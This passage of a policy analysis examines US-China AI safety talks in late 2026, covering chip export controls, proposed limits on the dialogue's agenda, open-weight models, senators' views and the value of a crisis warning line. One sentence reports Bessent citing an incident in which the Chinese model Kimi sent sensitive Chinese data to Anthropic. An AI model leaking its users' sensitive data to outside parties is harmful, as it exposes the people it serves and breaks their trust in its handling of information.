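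The most important measure for AI came on Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Controls on shipments alone don't prevent this, because a Chinese developer can train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips that never enter China. Bessent said afterwards that "the remote access has been curtailed", and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

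This rule also affects the coalition, because a data centre in a partner country that rents to Chinese customers could lose that business, whether or not its government has joined WAICO. The rule is better suited than the letter to protecting restricted chips, because it concerns who uses the hardware. It also shows partners that Commerce can impose costs on their companies for the sake of American policy towards China, while the president is heading to a friendly summit in China.

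The timing does not seem to have troubled Beijing enough to cancel the meeting. Ng described new friction over the restrictions, but Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any other foreign leader since taking power.

Bessent had also voiced differences between the Treasury's views and Lutnick's on how far to restrict chips, according to Reuters. On 20 November he played these down and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". A partner would not have learned much from that answer about whether the chip limits were a bargaining position or a fixed policy.

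### Should pressure and talks mix?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue between Washington and Beijing to be a regular exchange between technical experts about a short list of risks: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests for and reduces these risks. Neither would make promises in return for concessions.

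They would keep three subjects off the agenda:

1. **Chip controls.** Washington should neither relax them as payment for Chinese restraint nor use the safety talks as another means of holding back Chinese AI.
2. **China's policy of open-source release.** Experts could work together on making open models safer, but American negotiators should not press Beijing to abandon them.
3. **Chinese access to the best American models.** This might help Chinese defenders, but it is politically impossible in Washington.

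Of the recommendations, Bessent has come closest to ignoring the second. He said in September that the talks would cover open-weight models, and told Brown in October that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He thought China was releasing systems 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, without guardrails, for anyone to use. His example was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, which he thought had made Beijing take the danger more seriously.

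Telling Beijing about a danger is different from demanding that it close its models, and the public record contains no such demand. But the distinction would be hard to maintain for long. If the two sides agreed that models above a certain capability are too dangerous for criminals to have, then nobody should publish the weights of those models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on this point as an indirect attempt to weaken its companies. They add that Washington does not restrict American open models and has encouraged developers to release them.

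If Bessent's dialogue persuaded Beijing to hold back its strongest open-weight models, it could do more to weaken WAICO's appeal than the State Department's letter. Open-weight models are a large part of what China offers WAICO's members. Without the strongest ones, those governments would lose some protection against being cut off, and the American coalition would look better by comparison. Neither side has discussed this effect in public, but Beijing can presumably see it and so has a reason to resist, even if it shares the worry about criminals.

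Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the order against Anthropic, makes the more modest of two cases for pressure. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, quote his view that tougher chip controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", because both countries would still want to avoid disasters. McGuire agrees that the talks should not cover export controls. But he wants them to lead to agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander consider such agreements too much like arms control.

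Pressure did not prevent talks in the autumn, which supports his modest claim. Beijing went to New York after Bessent's accusations and to the Shenzhen meeting after the new chip limits.

The known results so far do not support the more ambitious argument, that pressure gets Washington a better deal because China will give something up to avoid sanctions or get chips. China agreed to talk, to exchange warnings and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these looks like a concession Washington had to extract, and Xi was already calling for human control. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 while China developed its own chips. If that continues, permission to buy American chips will give Washington less leverage.

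MacCarthy and Schonander's separation is difficult in any case, because the September discussion took place under the trade mechanism, with the same people who negotiate tariffs and rare earths. This gives the AI talks access to powerful officials and a regular place on the calendar. But a quarrel over soybeans or chips could delay an exchange about runaway agents, and either side may be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. A group of technical officials with its own schedule would be less exposed to both risks.

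### Is the dialogue worth having?

Senators' views on talking to Beijing about AI did not divide neatly by party. Semafor reported in May that James Lankford, a Republican, favoured discussing common parameters with the only other leading AI power. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it because he thought the two strongest countries needed "some baseline relationship", but he wanted details first. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought the contacts would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

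Blumenthal's worry is most justified if experts share methods. A laboratory explaining how it tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge may have to reveal which questions are dangerous and how its safeguards work. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would reduce the risk, but both sides would learn less.

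Supporters mostly defend the habit of talking more than any particular result. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to develop this habit before the first AI crisis, when officials will have to judge a message from people they may never have met. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts could make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized" (carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

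Sceptics can point out that a channel may fail when it is needed. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This is a reason to complete the channel rather than abandon it, but it is also a fair objection to treating the September announcement as if a working system already existed.

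Expectations had been low before the September summit. Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state who now chairs The Asia Group, thought a truce was one of the few things to hope for in the short term. Paul Triolo had hoped for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and the theft of models. The governments have announced the mechanism but no red lines.

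On balance the supporters have the better case, mainly because Washington gives up little under what the two sides have agreed. A warning line does not give China chips, and a statement about human control does not slow an American laboratory. But agreements this modest also bring limited benefit. Until officials decide who answers the line and what counts as an incident, it offers little more than a phone call from Bessent to He would.

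### What other governments could conclude

The talks with Beijing went ahead despite the reported letter, and Washington kept building its coalition during them. Between 15 and 19 November, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, tightened chip controls on China, and discussed AI with Xi, and none of these visibly disrupted the others.

The critics predicted that governments would use Washington's own dialogue to defend their dealings with WAICO. There is no clear case yet. Singapore's minister spoke in September of her country's broader relations with China and others, and Kazakhstan has not defended its double membership. Governments may not need the argument while nobody is forcing them to choose. It would also be undiplomatic to say to an American official, so they may have thought of it without saying it publicly.

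The critics also expected American officials to push less for exclusivity during the talks. The last reported case was Paul Kapur's warning in Astana in late August, before Bessent met He. The timing fits their prediction, but the State Department may instead have dropped the demand for other reasons or kept making it in private.

Bessent and Greer's next chance to add detail is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so tariffs will again compete with AI for attention.
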